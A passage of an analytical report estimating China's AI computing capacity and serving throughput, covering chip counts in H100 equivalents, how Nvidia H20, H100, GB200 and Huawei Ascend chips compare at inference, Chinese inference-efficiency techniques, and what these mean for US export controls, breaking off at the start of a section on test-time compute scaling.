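Claimed specifications can also mislead. Published speeds for Huawei's Ascend 910B range from 280 to 400 trillion 16-bit operations per second, according to You et al. The US Commerce Department estimated Huawei's 2025 production at 200,000 chips, while SemiAnalysis estimated it at about 800,000. The lower figure may include only chips made entirely in China.

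Weak software can keep a chip well below its rated speed. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek could not complete a training run for its R2 model on Huawei chips, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. If Chinese-made chips ran at 70 per cent of their rated speed, ChinaTalk's total would fall by about a tenth.

Official Chinese totals do not resolve the uncertainty. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) gives an official figure of 788 exaflops for June 2025, where one exaflop is a billion billion operations per second. This figure is for 16-bit numbers, so it represents about 800,000 H100e. The article also cites a forecast by IDC, a market research firm, of 1,037 exaflops by the end of that year. A reader of ChinaTalk's count pointed out a government speech that claimed 1,590 exaflops for the same date. That would be about 1.6 million H100e if it refers to 16-bit numbers,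 but only 800,000 if it refers to 8-bit ones. An official total is of little use unless readers know the size of the numbers and which machines it includes.

### Which figure to use

The right figure depends on the question.

| Question | Suitable figure |
|---|---|
| How much AI could Chinese developers run? | Accessible chips, about 2.8 million H100e in ChinaTalk's count |
| What would they have left without foreign rentals? | Chips in China, about 1.8 million H100e in the same count |
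| How much have Chinese companies acquired legally? | Owned chips, just over 5 per cent of the world total |
| How fast could China replace foreign chips? | Yearly domestic production, including 880,000 H100e from Huawei in 2026 |
| Could one lab carry out a frontier training run? | The largest cluster that lab can use |

National totals are least useful for judging a single training run. Epoch AI estimates, for example, that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre. The total of accessible chips is a better starting point for estimating how widely China can use AI, and analysts should test any conclusion at 1.8 million and 4.8 million H100e as well as at 2.8 million.

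## Converting chips into tokens served

If Chinese developers used all 2.8 million H100e in ChinaTalk's count to serve a large model, they could produce very roughly 2 to 3.5 billion output tokens per second. This estimate assumes slow service and no training. The number of tokens per H100e varies with the model, the length of each request and the speed users expect.

### Prefill, decode and batching

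A model handles a request in two stages. In *prefill*, it processes the whole input in parallel. In *decode*, it writes the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it. During prefill, the chip also stores a set of numbers for every input token, called the *KV cache* (for "keys and values"), so the model can refer back to the input without processing it again. The cache grows as the answer gets longer.

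A chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory before it can process any tokens. In prefill, it fetches them once and applies them to thousands of tokens, so it spends most of its time on arithmetic. In decode, it fetches them again for every new token, along with the KV cache, and does little arithmetic with them, so memory bandwidth usually limits decode speed.

Providers get more out of each fetch by *batching*, or generating the next token for many users at once. The users share the parameters, but each one has a separate KV cache, so a large batch needs a lot of memory. Larger batches also make each user wait longer for every token. In one example from SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, raising each user's speed from about 25 to 260 tokens per second cut a chip's total output from about 5,900 tokens per second to 200.

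### The larger of two times

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates serving capacity with a simple rule:

time = the larger of (operations ÷ arithmetic speed) and (bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth)

The rule works because a chip can calculate and move data at the same time, and one often takes much longer than the other.

Nvidia's H20 has an unusual balance of computing power and memory. *Together with SGLang* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares it with the H800, the earlier chip for the Chinese market. The H20 does 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, while the H800 does 1,979 trillion. But the H20 has slightly more memory, 96 gigabytes against 80, and higher memory bandwidth, 4 terabytes per second against 3.35.

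Suppose a model stores each parameter in one byte and uses all of them for every token. Each user in a batch needs two operations per byte fetched, a multiplication and an addition. The H20 can do 74 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte, so arithmetic becomes the limit at 37 users. The H800 can do about 590, so it reaches that limit at about 295 users. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, which raises both numbers, but the H20 still reaches its arithmetic limit at about an eighth of the H800's batch size.

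### Epoch AI's example

Epoch AI applied the rule to Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from Moonshot, on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. The rack can do 720 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second and move 576 terabytes of data per second. The model has 1 trillion parameters, which take up 500 gigabytes at 4 bits each, and uses 32 billion of them for each token. Each request has 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. The times for *B* simultaneous users are as follows.

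1. Prefill arithmetic takes about *B* milliseconds. At two operations per active parameter, 8,000 tokens need 512 trillion operations, or 0.7 milliseconds per user. Relating each token to the earlier ones takes up the rest.
2. Prefill data movement takes 0.9 + 0.0005*B* milliseconds. The rack fetches the parameters once and writes 280 megabytes of KV cache per user.
3. Decode data movement takes 868 + 0.5*B* milliseconds. The rack fetches the parameters 1,000 times, once per output token, and reads every user's cache each time.
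4. Decode arithmetic takes 0.5*B* milliseconds. Epoch AI also gives a figure of 0.3*B*, but uses the larger one in its total.

With 100 users, prefill needs 100 milliseconds of arithmetic and 1 millisecond of data movement, while decode needs 50 milliseconds of arithmetic and 918 milliseconds of data movement.

Providers can overlap the stages by running one batch's prefill on arithmetic units that would otherwise sit idle during another batch's decode. With *B* users, the arithmetic takes 1.5*B* milliseconds and the data movement takes 869 + 0.5*B* milliseconds, and the cycle lasts as long as the slower of the two. The two times are equal at 869 users. With 100 users the rack produces about 109,000 output tokens per second, and output rises with each extra user up to 869. Beyond that, arithmetic is the limit and output stays at 1,000 tokens every 1.5 milliseconds, or about 670,000 per second.

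Epoch AI's full calculation also includes *speculative decoding*, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them at once. The calculation gives a little over 600,000 tokens per second.

Real racks fall short of their specifications, so Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 benchmark runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same architecture. In the best fit, chips reached 65 per cent of their rated arithmetic speed and 30 per cent of their rated bandwidth, with a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per token. This lowered the estimate to 400,000 output tokens per second. At 35 tokens per second per user, the slowest speed Epoch AI thought users would accept, the rack could serve about 11,400 people at once.

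By the end of 2025 Nvidia had sold about 27,000 GB200 racks and 21,000 of the newer GB300 racks. The GB200 racks alone would produce 10.8 billion tokens per second, and the GB300s would bring the total to about 20 billion. This total covers only these chips, which make up roughly 40 per cent of the world's AI computing power.

### Longer inputs

World output falls steeply as the input gets longer.

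| Input per request | Output per request | World output per second | Input and output per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 20 billion | 180 billion |
| 25,000 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 6 billion | 156 billion |
| 128,000 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 500 million | about 65 billion |

The last column, calculated from Epoch AI's figures, shows that most of this fall comes from processing the extra input. When the input grows 16-fold, output falls by a factor of 40, but total tokens processed fall only by a factor of about three. The total falls because relating each token to all the earlier ones takes more computation in a longer text.

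The 500 million figure is probably too low for agents. Epoch AI treated each request as new, but an agent sends much the same text at every step, and a provider can keep the KV cache for that text instead of repeating the prefill. In the coding sessions in SemiAnalysis's agent benchmark, the median input is 140,000 tokens, and providers could in theory take about 99 per cent of it from the cache. Caching removes most of the prefill arithmetic, but the chip still has to hold and read the long cache during decode.

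The figure of 20 billion may be too high. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T — GB200 NVL72 vs MI355X* reports 13,143 tokens per second per GB200 at 50 tokens per second per user. That total includes input, so with eight input tokens for each output token, a full rack produces about 105,000 output tokens per second, a quarter of Epoch AI's estimate. Serving each user more slowly would close part of the gap, because total throughput falls sharply as speed per user rises. In SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T — GB200 NVL72 vs GB300 NVL72*, going from 64 to 103 tokens per second per user cut the total from 8,980 tokens per second per chip to 1,545. Better software may close more of the gap. SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Kimi K2.6*, with results up to August 2026, listed only 4,594 for the GB200 at 50 tokens per second per user.

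### A check against DeepSeek's fleet

DeepSeek is one of the few companies that have published the output of a working fleet. Its *DeepSeek-V3/R1 Inference System Overview*, from March 2025, covers 24 hours of serving its V3 and R1 models to all users. Pandaily's *DeepSeek Discloses A Theoretical Cost-Profit Ratio of 545%* reports that DeepSeek used an average of 226.75 servers (about 1,814 chips) and a peak of 278, with eight H800s in each server.

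According to Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*, which reproduces the overview, the fleet took in 608 billion tokens, 342 billion of them from cache, and generated 168 billion. A prefill server handled about 73,700 input tokens per second, including cached ones, and a decode server generated about 14,800. Users received 20 to 22 tokens per second.

These numbers are consistent. At the stated rates, the day's input of 7.0 million tokens per second would occupy 95 servers and its output of 1.9 million per second would occupy 131. Together that is nearly all of the 227 servers.

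DeepSeek's decode servers generated about 1,850 tokens per second per chip, but the average across the whole fleet was about 1,070 because many chips were running prefill. Multiplying a decode benchmark by a country's total number of chips would therefore overstate output by more than 70 per cent if the country had DeepSeek's mix of work.

At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip per hour, the fleet cost $87,072 a day. That is about 52 cents per million output tokens, including the cost of processing the input.

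An outside test supports these rates. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes a system of 96 H100s running free software. With 2,000-token inputs, it processed 52,300 input tokens and generated 22,300 output tokens per second per server.

### Two ways to measure the H20

China bought about 1.5 million H20s. Their share of serving capacity looks very different depending on which property of the chip an analyst counts.

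ChinaTalk puts the arithmetic throughput of these 1.5 million H20s at 223,658 H100e. That is 2.6 per cent of the throughput of the 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips in Epoch AI's example, which come to 8.5 million H100e at about 2.5 each. The H20s' total memory bandwidth is about 6 million terabytes per second, almost 22 per cent of the 27.6 million for the 48,000 Nvidia racks.

The true figure should lie between the two because serving includes both prefill and decode. Published tests of DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models help narrow the range. Zhang and colleagues, who run inference at the Chinese company Ant Group, measured 16,500 input and 5,700 output tokens per second on a server of eight H20s. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (2025) gives two results for the GB200, depending on how many bits the system used for each number. The last column of this table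 combines prefill and decode for requests with eight input tokens per output token.

| Chip | 8-bit operations per second | Memory bandwidth per second | Input tokens per second | Output tokens per second | Output with prefill included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 296 trillion | 4 terabytes | 2,060 | 710 | 190 |
| H100 | 1,979 trillion | 3.35 terabytes | 6,540 | 2,790 | 630 |
| GB200, more bits | 5,000 trillion | 8 terabytes | 18,471 | 9,087 | 1,840 |
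| GB200, fewer bits | 5,000 trillion | 8 terabytes | 26,156 | 13,386 | 2,630 |

On these figures, an H20 does 7 to 10 per cent of the work of a GB200. If GB300s perform like GB200s, China's H20s can do about 3 to 5 per cent of the work of the world's GB200s and GB300s. This is much closer to the arithmetic figure than to the bandwidth figure. The H20 test used inputs about twice as long as the other tests did, so these estimates may slightly understate the H20's performance.

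Memory bandwidth matters less than expected because providers use large batches. Zhang and colleagues found that arithmetic capacity limited the H20 in large batches, even during decode. With 32 users per chip, speculative decoding reduced output by 18 per cent because the chip had no spare arithmetic capacity to check the extra drafted tokens.

The H20 does much better with few users. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) reports that a server of eight H20s with extra memory gave a single user 271 tokens per second, against 383.7 on Nvidia's B300. The B300 has about 46 times the peak arithmetic speed but only 1.67 times the memory bandwidth. Serving one user at a time is far too expensive for an ordinary service, so this result mainly applies to customers who pay extra for speed.

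This difference also explains the common claim that the H20 is 20 per cent faster than the H100 at inference. The Institute for Progress made this claim, and Somala gave the same figure but specified small batches. In the large-batch tests above, an H20 generated only about a quarter as many tokens as an H100.

The tests also give a rough conversion rate. Dividing the last column by each chip's H100e value gives about 630 output tokens per second per H100e for the H100 and 1,270 for the H20, with the GB200 in between. H100e therefore understates the H20's serving capacity, but by at most about a factor of two. At these rates, 2.8 million H100e would produce 1.8 to 3.5 billion output tokens per second. A stock of 1.8 to 4.8 million H100e would produce about 1.1 to 6 billion.

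This illustration probably overstates what China can serve. It assumes that every chip is serving users, that demand never drops and that Chinese-made chips perform as well as their specifications suggest. The H20 result also comes from a service that gave each user only about 15 tokens per second. At 33 tokens per second per user, each chip's decode output fell from 714 tokens per second to 423.

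### Huawei's Ascend 910C

Huawei's own figures suggest that its Ascend 910C is good at decode. *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025) reports 2,400 output tokens per second per chip on DeepSeek's model, with each user receiving 20 tokens per second. An H20 produced 675 at the same per-user speed. ChinaTalk counts 650,000 910Cs, which at that rate could generate about 1.6 billion tokens per second, compared with 1 billion for all of China's H20s.

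Neither total includes prefill, and Huawei's test system finished processing every input before it began generating output. Huawei's result is higher than the 1,850 that DeepSeek got from each H800 in daily use. Yet Somala reports that DeepSeek's own work with the 910C achieved only 60 per cent of an H100's inference performance. The Huawei figure is therefore best treated as an upper estimate.

Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026) report in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* that DeepSeek has run part of its official service on Huawei chips since it released V4. They planned to compare the Huawei chips with Nvidia's H200 and B200 under the same test conditions, but the June article did not include that comparison. Huawei now sells two versions of its next chip that have the same processor but different memory. The 950PR is a cheaper version for prefill, and the 950DT has faster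 memory for decode and training.

### Whether older chips stay useful

Somala estimates that a chip one generation old gives 60 to 70 per cent of current performance. That is close to what you would expect from memory bandwidth alone when comparing Nvidia's A100, at about 2 terabytes per second, with the H100, at about 3.35. The estimate does not hold when comparing the H100 with the GB200 on a large model.

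SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 — GB200 NVL72 vs H100 Performance per Dollar* gives a cost per million tokens of 8.2 cents on the GB200 and 59 cents on the H100 when each user gets 54 tokens per second. Dividing each chip's hourly cost by its cost per token shows that an H100 produces about 9 per cent as many tokens per hour as a GB200. At 100 tokens per second per user, it produces only 3 per cent as many.

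The H100 falls so far behind partly because of its memory capacity. DeepSeek R1's parameters take about 670 gigabytes at one byte each, but a server of eight H100s has only 640, so the model has to run across several servers with slower links between them. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but more and faster memory. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200* reports 982 tokens per second per chip at a similar speed per user, which is almost twice the H100's output but about a sixth of the GB200's.

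These comparisons depend heavily on software. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100*, based on tests from February 2026, gives 74 tokens per second for the H100 at 50 tokens per second per user, while the cost comparison implies about 550 at a slightly higher speed per user. In SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T — GB300 NVL72 vs H200*, the GB300 produces 169 times as many tokens per chip as the H200, but the H200 system was serving only one user, so the result is weak evidence of what a well-run group of H200s could do.

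Somala was right that older chips stay useful for inference. In August 2026 LMSYS reported that H20s generated 4,670 tokens per second per server with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a new model with 1.6 trillion parameters, while giving each user about 36 tokens per second. For a company that can't buy better chips, even a tenth of a GB200's output is worth having. But using the 60 to 70 per cent figure to estimate China's serving capacity will greatly overstate it.

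### Which limits restrict serving

For ordinary services with large batches, the limit on arithmetic speed matters most. The October 2023 rule therefore restricted inference more than critics of the H20 suggested. At eight input tokens per output token, the H20 does about 30 per cent of the work of an H100.

A limit on memory bandwidth would mainly affect fast responses and small batches. In 2025 IFP proposed either adding bandwidth to the export thresholds or restricting all data-centre AI chips packaged with controlled high-bandwidth memory. The bandwidth threshold in the January 2026 rule allows the H200, which moves 4.8 terabytes per second. That is a fifth more than the standard H20, but the H200 has almost seven times the arithmetic speed. Selling it to China would relax the limit on arithmetic speed, which matters most for serving many users cheaply.

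Memory capacity matters most for long texts. LMSYS found that one server of eight H20s, even with 141 gigabytes per chip, could serve only one user at a time when the input was 1 million tokens long. Spreading the model over two servers raised the limit to four users. Controls on high-bandwidth memory therefore reduce the number of long requests that Chinese-made chips can handle, as well as the number of chips Huawei can make.

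Fast links between chips have become more important as models have grown. Shan and colleagues attribute much of the GB300's advantage to having 72 chips on one fast network, so that a model divided among them rarely has to use slower connections. The H20 was designed after the export rules dropped their limit on link speed, and its links to other chips in the same server are more than twice as fast as the H800's. Chinese companies still can't legally import the 72-chip racks, though some could rent them abroad.

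Enough weaker chips can make up for all these limits. It takes 10 to 14 H20s to match one GB200, based on test results for DeepSeek's models. IFP reported in 2025 that Chinese companies had ordered another 1.3 million H20s, enough to match roughly 95,000 to 135,000 GB200s, though the H20s would need far more space and equipment.

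## Adjusting for Chinese gains in inference efficiency

Chinese developers have made large models several times cheaper to serve through better designs and better use of their chips. These savings let China produce more tokens, but they do much less to close its gap with the United States, because Chinese labs publish many of their methods and American companies can use them too.

An analyst also has to avoid counting the savings twice, because the estimate that China's chips could produce 1.8 to 3.5 billion output tokens per second came from tests of DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models, which already use several of these techniques.

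### Mixture-of-experts models

A *mixture-of-experts* model divides most of its parameters among many small networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, according to *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023, since revised). It does about an eighteenth of the arithmetic of a model that uses all 671 billion. The real saving is smaller, because a model that uses every parameter for each token could match DeepSeek-V3 with far fewer than 671 billion.

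Comparing models of similar quality is fairer. DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that the base version of V4-Flash beat that of V3.2 on most of its internal tests. V4-Flash uses 13 billion parameters per token, about a third as many as V3.2. Better training may account for part of this gain.

The technique saves arithmetic but not memory, because the chips have to hold every expert and a large batch of users needs nearly all of them at each step. Providers therefore spread the experts over many chips, which then spend time sending data to one another. Kimi (2026), the website for Moonshot's models, recommends running Kimi K3 on at least 64 closely linked chips. DeepSeek's software for V4 hides much of this delay by computing with one group of experts while the data for the next is in transit. On Nvidia and Huawei chips, this made ordinary inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as with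 strong software that lacked the feature.

### A worked example of latent attention

*Multi-head latent attention*, which DeepSeek introduced in its V2 model, shrinks the KV cache. A model relates each token to earlier ones through many *attention heads* working in parallel, and each head normally stores its own key and value for every token. With latent attention, the model stores one short list of numbers per token and computes every head's key and value from it.

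codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* gives the dimensions needed to calculate the saving for K3.

1. Without latent attention, each of 96 heads would store a key and a value of 128 numbers each. At 2 bytes per number, each layer of the model would need 96 × 2 × 128 × 2 = 49,152 bytes per token.
2. With latent attention, a layer stores 576 numbers per token, or 1,152 bytes. This is about 43 times less.

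K3 uses latent attention in only 24 of its 93 layers, according to its published configuration (*The Capability Convergence Hypothesis*, 2026). The other 69 use *linear attention*, which adds each new token to a running summary of fixed size. These summaries take up about 0.23 gigabytes per request, however long the text. K3 still uses latent attention in some layers because a fixed-size summary can't reliably return an exact word from much earlier in the text.

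This table extends codepointer's figures to the whole model, as an illustration.

| Length of text | No latent attention | Latent attention in all layers | K3's mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 37 GB | 0.86 GB | 0.45 GB |
| 128,000 tokens | 585 GB | 14 GB | 3.8 GB |
| 1 million tokens | 4,571 GB | 107 GB | 28 GB |

An H20 has 96 gigabytes of memory. Without latent attention, a single user's million-token text would fill 48 gigabytes. With K3's design, one H20 could hold three such texts if it held nothing else.

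The saving over common practice is smaller than 43-fold, because many models already let several heads share keys and values. With eight shared sets per layer, which DeepSeek calls common, each layer would store 4,096 bytes per token. The cache with latent attention is only about 3.6 times smaller than that.

Epoch AI estimates that latent attention also roughly quadruples the arithmetic that attention needs during decode. The trade-off is worthwhile on a chip with spare arithmetic capacity, but the H20 has little to spare when it processes large batches.

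### Sparse attention

Even with a smaller cache, a model normally reads all of it for every new token. DeepSeek's *sparse attention*, which V3.2 already used, adds a low-compute scoring step that selects the most relevant earlier tokens, and the model reads only those.

V4 combines this with further compression. Some layers merge each small group of tokens into one cache entry and read only the highest-scoring entries. Other layers merge much larger groups and read every entry. Both kinds also keep the most recent tokens uncompressed, since these tend to matter most.

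DeepSeek estimates that V4-Pro, the larger V4 model, needs 27 per cent of V3.2's arithmetic per token and 10 per cent of its KV cache when the text is 1 million tokens long. For V4-Flash, it estimates 10 and 7 per cent. DeepSeek calculated these savings from the models' designs, and they apply only to very long texts. On a short text, V4-Pro should need about a third more arithmetic per token than V3.2, because the parameters account for most of the arithmetic and V4-Pro uses 49 billion of them per token instead of 37 billion.

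Tests on H20s suggest a modest gain at ordinary lengths. LMSYS got about 580 output tokens per second per chip from V4-Pro, while Ant Group's engineers had earlier got 423 from DeepSeek's older models at similar speeds per user. V4's design may explain only part of the increase, because the LMSYS test used H20s with more memory and newer software.

### Low precision and speculative decoding

Storing each parameter in fewer bits saves memory and makes the parameter faster to fetch. V4 stores most of its experts' parameters in 4 bits instead of the usual 8. V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion parameters would take up 1,600 gigabytes at 8 bits, but take up little more than 800 at 4 bits. A server with eight chips of the higher-memory version of the H20 has 1,128 gigabytes, so the model fits on one server only at the lower precision.

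The saving in arithmetic requires new hardware. According to DeepSeek, existing chips multiply a 4-bit number by an 8-bit number no faster than they multiply two 8-bit numbers, though future chips could be a third more efficient.

Rounding can make a model less accurate. DeepSeek and Moonshot reduce this problem by simulating the rounding late in training, so the model adapts to it. Developers can also round a finished model. Zuo, Lin and colleagues (2025) converted R1 to 8-bit whole numbers for Huawei's chips in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*. The converted model's accuracy was comparable to that of DeepSeek's official service on 16 benchmarks.

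Speculative decoding saves time rather than memory. DeepSeek's models have a built-in component that drafts tokens. Epoch AI estimates that the technique triples decode output at a given batch size and raises total output by a factor of 1.6 to 2. In large batches it helps little and can reduce output, as it did on the H20.

### Savings across many chips

Providers can also save compute by running prefill and decode on separate groups of chips. *To Keep or Not to Keep* (2026) lists three systems that do this: Splitwise, DistServe and Moonshot's Mooncake. The separation stops one user's long input from delaying another user's output, and it lets the provider adjust the size of each group to demand.

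Mooncake also stores KV caches in the ordinary memory and solid-state drives of Moonshot's servers, much of which would otherwise go unused. Any server can then reuse a cache that another computed.

In *Mooncake*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2025) tested Moonshot's system of the same name by replaying real conversations on 128 A800 chips with a stand-in for the Llama 3 70B model. The system handled 59 to 498 per cent more requests than standard software, with the largest gain under the strictest limit on delays. In Moonshot's own service, it handled 115 per cent more requests on A800s and 107 per cent more on H800s than the company's previous systems. These production results are better evidence of the saving, and they mean Moonshot roughly doubled the capacity of its existing chips.

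Alibaba's Aegaeon system reduces the time chips sit idle. Alibaba's cloud offers hundreds of models, and *Aegaeon* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that 94 per cent of them received only 1.35 per cent of requests while occupying 17.7 per cent of about 30,000 chips. The system lets several models share a chip by switching between them partway through their answers. In a trial with 47 models, it reduced the number of H20s needed from 1,192 to 213.

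That 82 per cent saving applies only to rarely used models. If Alibaba achieved it for all such models, it would free about 14.5 per cent of the 30,000 chips. The popular models would then have about 18 per cent more chips, which is useful but far from a fivefold increase.

Huawei's CloudMatrix384 links 384 of its Ascend chips on one network that lets them exchange data quickly, which suits mixture-of-experts models. Zuo and colleagues report that when serving R1, each chip processed 6,688 input tokens per second and generated 1,943 output tokens per second, with each user receiving at least 20 per second. When they required more than three times that speed for each user, output fell to 538 tokens per second per chip. They also report that the system produced more tokens than Nvidia's H100 or H800 for each unit of rated arithmetic speed. This ratio measures how fully the software uses the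 chip, so a chip with a lower rating can score well while producing fewer tokens. Most of the team works at Huawei, so an outside test would be stronger evidence.

### Which gains to add to the estimate

Multiplying all these gains together would overstate the total improvement because they overlap, many apply only to long texts or small batches, and the earlier token estimate already includes some of them.

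| Technique | Add it to the earlier estimate? |
|---|---|
| Mixture of experts and latent attention | No, the tested models already had both |
| V4's attention design | Yes, for long texts |
| 4-bit parameters | Yes, where memory is the limit |
| Speculative decoding | Rarely, because the tests used large batches |
| Separating prefill from decode | No, the tests already did this |
| Reusing stored KV caches | Yes |
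| Sharing chips among models | No, the estimate already assumed that every chip was busy |

Reusing caches makes the largest difference in ordinary service. The earlier estimate assumed eight input tokens for each output token and no cached input. In DeepSeek's published figures for one day in late February 2025, 56 per cent of input tokens came from a cache, which would raise China's output by 70 to 80 per cent. Kimi reports that more than 90 per cent of input comes from the cache in coding work. At 90 per cent, China's output would roughly triple, to between 6 and 10 billion tokens per second. This illustration assumes that cached input takes no computation and keeps the ratio of eight to one, although coding agents usually read far more input for each output token.

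*Kimi K3* (2026) reports an improvement of about 2.5 times in "scaling efficiency" over K2, which is Moonshot's best-known efficiency figure for K3. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* explains that this refers to how much a model improves for a given amount of training compute. The figure does not belong in this calculation because it doesn't measure how many tokens a chip can serve.

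### Whether efficiency can offset the controls

Somala argued that efficiency could more than make up for the missing chips. If export controls left China with one-fifteenth as much hardware as the United States, but China ran inference 30 times as efficiently, it could run nearly twice as much inference. The arithmetic is correct, since China's inference relative to America's is its efficiency advantage divided by its hardware disadvantage, and 30 ÷ 15 is 2.

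The figure of 30 is the weak point. It comes from Somala's estimate that R1 cost about 27 times less to run than OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model of similar ability. That estimate is the ratio of the two companies' prices, $60 per million output tokens for o1 and $2.19 for R1, and prices include profit. By DeepSeek's own figures, billing a day's tokens at R1's prices would have brought in about 6.5 times the cost of renting the chips.

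Even an accurate comparison of two models' costs would not show which country can run inference more efficiently. DeepSeek published R1's parameters, so American companies could run it on their own chips. If they did, China's efficiency advantage on that model would disappear, and 15 times as much hardware would again mean about 15 times as much inference. China would come out ahead only if Americans kept using an expensive model for work that a free one could do almost as well.

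Somala's hardware figure, however, may understate China's computing power. If chips are counted by location, America has about seven times as much AI computing power as China. China could then run about 14 per cent as much inference as America at equal efficiency, and 29 per cent if it were twice as efficient.

Chinese labs would struggle to keep a twofold advantage in inference efficiency while they publish so much. When a reader asked ChinaTalk whether Western companies could copy Chinese gains in inference, the reply was that the gains were "readily transferable". By August 2026, the Mooncake project was listing improvements to its packages for ROCm, the software for AMD's chips. Moonshot also contributed code for K3's caching method to vLLM, a free program for serving models.

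Somala warned that Chinese labs could start keeping their methods secret, which would give them an advantage until others caught up. American labs may already have such an advantage. They publish so little about how they serve their best models that outsiders cannot tell which country is more efficient.

Some techniques also help newer chips more than older ones. Somala acknowledged that latent attention widens the gap between them on short and medium texts, because it makes arithmetic the bottleneck instead of memory. Mixture-of-experts models benefit from large groups of closely linked chips, but Chinese companies can't legally import Nvidia's 72-chip racks. Smaller caches and 4-bit parameters, by contrast, are especially useful to a country short of high-bandwidth memory.

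Efficiency gains matter even if every country shares them equally. If a new method doubles output everywhere, the ratio of American to Chinese output stays the same, but Chinese companies can serve twice as many people. Efficiency gains are therefore a weak reason to think China can catch up with America's capacity, but a much stronger reason to doubt that controls can hold Chinese use below some fixed level.

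### Whether scarcity caused the gains

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* argues that the controls led directly to more efficient Chinese methods because "scarcity fosters innovation". If so, the controls have partly defeated their own purpose. The article is mainly about training, but the same reasoning applies to inference.

There is some evidence that chip constraints have pushed Chinese companies to get more from each chip. Qin and colleagues wrote that Moonshot usually couldn't add chips when demand rose because supply was uncertain, so its system turned away requests that it expected to answer too slowly. That gave the company a strong reason to improve efficiency. DeepSeek's work on hiding communication delays between chips is another likely case, since it trained V3 on H800s, whose links had been deliberately slowed.

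However, efficiency also saves money, so every AI company has a reason to pursue it. Researchers at Google, which faced no export controls, did much of the early work on both mixture-of-experts models and speculative decoding. The Wire China notes that American labs regularly release smaller and cheaper models, and that a shortage of compute limits the experiments labs use to find better methods. Aegaeon would have been worth building for a cloud company in any country if it had thousands of chips waiting for rare requests.

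RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) suggests that DeepSeek's gains may have depended on chips it acquired before the controls, including a cluster of 10,000 A100s. On that view, DeepSeek succeeded partly because it had more compute than most Chinese companies. Scarcity probably influenced which problems Chinese engineers worked on, but the evidence doesn't show that it sped up their overall progress.

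### Where the savings go

A lab that makes inference more efficient can use the gain to serve more people or to run a larger model. Moonshot chose a larger model. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a model that uses 32 billion parameters per token. K3, released a year later, uses 104 billion, so each token needs more than three times as much arithmetic, excluding attention.

Suppose Chinese providers took 90 per cent of their input from caches and so could produce 6 to 10 billion tokens per second with a model like DeepSeek-V3. If they switched to one like K3, which uses 2.8 times as many parameters per token, users would get much better answers, but output would fall to roughly 2 to 4 billion tokens per second, about the same as the estimate before accounting for caching.

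Developers don't always use efficiency gains to deliver the same performance with less compute. DeepSeek's small V4-Flash model matches or beats an older, larger one on many tasks, but DeepSeek presents V4's savings mainly as a way to make longer tasks and more reasoning practical, both of which use more tokens.

Moonshot's efficiency gains did not prevent it from pausing new subscriptions in July 2026, which genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* attributes to a lack of compute. Epoch AI estimates that the worldwide capacity to serve a given model grows about 3.4-fold a year, while token use grows about tenfold. Efficiency would have to improve almost threefold every year to keep up, and each improvement also makes new uses affordable.

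## Measuring the extra compute that reasoning models and agents need

A long piece of reasoning can take about ten times as much compute as an ordinary chatbot answer, and an agent's task can take twenty to several hundred times as much. A country might therefore have enough chips to answer everyone's questions but far too few to give everyone an agent. Whether export controls cause such a shortage depends on how many people want long reasoning and agents, and how quickly better models reduce the compute required.

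### How accuracy rises with compute

*Test-time compute* is the computation a model uses while it answers. A provider can increase it by letting the model reason for longer, or by running several attempts and choosing among them. On many tests, each equal gain in score requires multiplying the number of tokens by the same factor. METR (2026), a research group that tests AI models, calls this log-linear scaling because the score rises linearly with the logarithm of spending.

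OpenAI published the best-known example in 2024 with o1. As compute per question rose 100-fold, o1's accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from about 20 to 80 per cent, or about 30 points for each tenfold increase. If 20 per cent accuracy takes 1 unit of compute per question, 50 per cent takes 10 and 80 per cent takes 100, so the second 30-point gain needs ten times as much extra compute as the first. Each step along the horizontal axis of OpenAI's chart multiplies the compute, so the rising line can obscure how much extra compute these gains need. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* warns that many people have misread such results.

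MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* compared models' scores with the number of tokens they used and found that scores level off past a certain point.

### Curves measured in 2026

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six OpenAI and Anthropic models far more tokens than benchmarks usually allow. Most of the team works at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The token budgets include input, output and reasoning tokens. The table's last column is calculated from the other two.

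| Benchmark | Increase in token budget | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
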